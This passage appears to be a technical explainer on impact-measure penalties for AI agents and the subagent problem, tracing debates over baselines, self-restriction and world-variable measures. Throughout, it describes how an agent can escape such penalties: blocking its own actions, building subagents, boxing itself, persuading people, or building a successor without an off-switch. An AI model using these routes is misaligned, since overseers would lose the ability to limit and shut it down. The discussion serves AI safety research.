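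With the brake on, the robot's attainable utility is 0.478 everywhere on the route, in the actual state and in every baseline state, so there is no difference to penalize. Rollouts change nothing, because nothing in this world moves while the robot waits. (Armstrong thought that a rollout would shrink the penalty by a factor of γ for each step of waiting. Turner pointed out that rollouts compare what the agent could get after waiting in both cases, with no extra discount.)

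In a world that changes on its own, the baseline value would drift and the brake would have to adjust to match. *Appendix* similarly cautions that subagents may be easier or harder to design under an inaction baseline when the world is dynamic.

In a follow-up, Armstrong concluded that the subagent problem comes from the optimization inside the penalty's measure ("the most the agent could collect"), not from the stepwise baseline, which resets every turn. A penalty that depends only on the current and previous states is an ordinary reward function, and an agent gains nothing under it by giving up moves it wouldn't make. If the penalty also depends on the agent's available actions, the agent can lower it by changing which actions are available.

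### When a restriction is welcome

Turner agreed that the other baselines share the fault. He wrote that if reaching the main goal also makes the agent better at an auxiliary one, the agent will accept a small loss to restrict its later abilities. He thought researchers would be much closer to solving the subagent problem if they could remove this incentive without bringing back interference or offsetting. When Armstrong raised the same objection to Turner's revised penalty, Turner again largely agreed.

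But he added that the incentive is sometimes good, because it can lead an agent to gain narrow, specialized power instead of general power. A machine that can only turn one valve is safer than one that can operate the whole plant. If the robot really could do nothing except walk to the blue button, few designers would object to its passing the red one.

To avoid the penalty, the agent only has to limit its ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards. In the world with the glowing squares, the agent starts three moves from the red button and can reach it only by teleporting. Suppose it restricts itself so that any trip to the red button takes three turns, then steps on a glowing square. Its attainable utility stays at 7.29, so it incurs no penalty, yet it can now teleport immediately to any square except the red button's. Earlier, the agent needed an independent subagent to gain this much freedom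 without a penalty.

A longer list of auxiliary rewards would force the agent to give up more, and might produce the specialization Turner had in mind. The restriction would also have to last, but Armstrong's block expires. In the 12-turn version, the robot ends up on the blue button with all its abilities restored. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize this recovery, because it happens in the baseline too.

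### Consistent on paper

Rohin Shah replied that the inconsistency comes from leaving the block out of the state. Attainable utility gives the agent a reward that depends on states and actions, and agents that maximize such rewards are normally consistent over time. The robot seems inconsistent because two states that look identical get different penalties, depending on whether it has blocked itself. If the state includes a variable for the block, the inconsistency disappears, and the robot prefers states in which the block is on, much as it prefers states closer to the blue button.

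Shah didn't regard this as a solution. The agent's reward now depends on whether it has restricted itself, which designers don't want to reward. Armstrong reached the same conclusion in his follow-up. One can describe a state in which "south" has the same effect as a no-op, instead of deleting "south" from the robot's list of actions. The robot is then consistent by the formal definition, and it behaves exactly as before.

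One commenter suggested that something outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent were unrestricted. That would deal with the block, since the designers know which moves the robot started with. It works less well for physical restrictions, because a robot that has given away its legs really can't reach the button, and a penalty on lost abilities should reflect that.

The equivalent fix for subagents would be to count what the subagent could do if it chose to. Armstrong considered this, but it again requires a definition of a subagent, and the subagent might not make choices at all. It could be a machine that only goes straight ahead, or even a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and Armstrong saw no clear difference between a path fixed by momentum and one fixed by a program.

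### The agent in the box

Armstrong's boxed agent is an extreme case of self-restriction. It is shut inside a less restricted copy of itself and has given up every action except speech. Suppose the red button is again eight steps from the agent's starting point, and the copy promises to press it exactly eight turns after any request. The agent's attainable utility then stays at its baseline value of 0.430 for as long as the copy could keep that promise, even if the agent never speaks.

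The robot's brake is a built-in mechanism that slows it down if it heads for the red button. In the subagent case, the mechanism is a separate subagent that carries the agent and is free to do almost anything else.

A penalty meant to discourage power becomes easier to avoid as the subagent gains power. *Appendix* points out that a powerful subagent has many ways to hold its builder's expected rewards at the right level. For example, if it learns to teleport, it can keep its promise from anywhere in the world.

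Naiff and Goel also call the subagent a symptom of a more general issue. In their example, the agent could persuade a person to do its bidding instead of building a machine, much as an AI confined to a box might talk its keepers into helping it. The agent can escape the penalty this way without giving up any abilities, because the measure covers only what this one agent could achieve, and a person who won't take orders adds nothing to that. An agent can therefore exploit an agent-indexed measure in two ways, by restricting what it could do itself or by leaving the work to someone whose abilities don't count as its own.

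### What a better baseline could fix

Armstrong's diagnosis doesn't cover every subagent. The idle builder in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* places no limit on future actions, yet it gets around even a world-variable measure when the stepwise baseline is used without rollouts. This doesn't require a second machine either, since the agent could set its own arms running on a timer and then take no-ops. Here the fault lies in the baseline, and rollouts or a fixed baseline can repair it.

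No choice among the four baselines repairs the other fault, and neither does removing the baseline. A commenter under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* considered penalizing the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals without comparing it to anything. The commenter noted that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming good at those goals. It would also have more reason than before to restrict itself, since only an agent with no ability would avoid the penalty.

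A world-variable measure removes the incentive. If the penalty depends on whether anyone has pressed the red button, the robot gains nothing from a block or a brake, because neither changes whether the button has been pressed. The same is true of the crates, provided that the baseline catches delayed effects. But the robot can then walk past the red button without penalty, so if the designer considers its presence there dangerous, the measure needs another variable that records it. Naiff and Goel accept that a more powerful agent could also do more damage under twenty billion questions, though they expect power to undermine that measure less than it undermines reachability.

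The variables also have to describe the world, not what the agent could do in it. Nayebi's low-impact term nearly meets this requirement, because its auxiliary functions depend on the state and not on the agent's best plan. One of them equals 1 if the off-switch works, meaning that the agent would shut down if it waited and a person then told it to. This condition is still hypothetical, but it assumes the agent waits, so the agent can't change the value by giving up other actions. The function covers only the agent's own off-switch, though, so the agent can keep the value at 1 while building a successor that has none.
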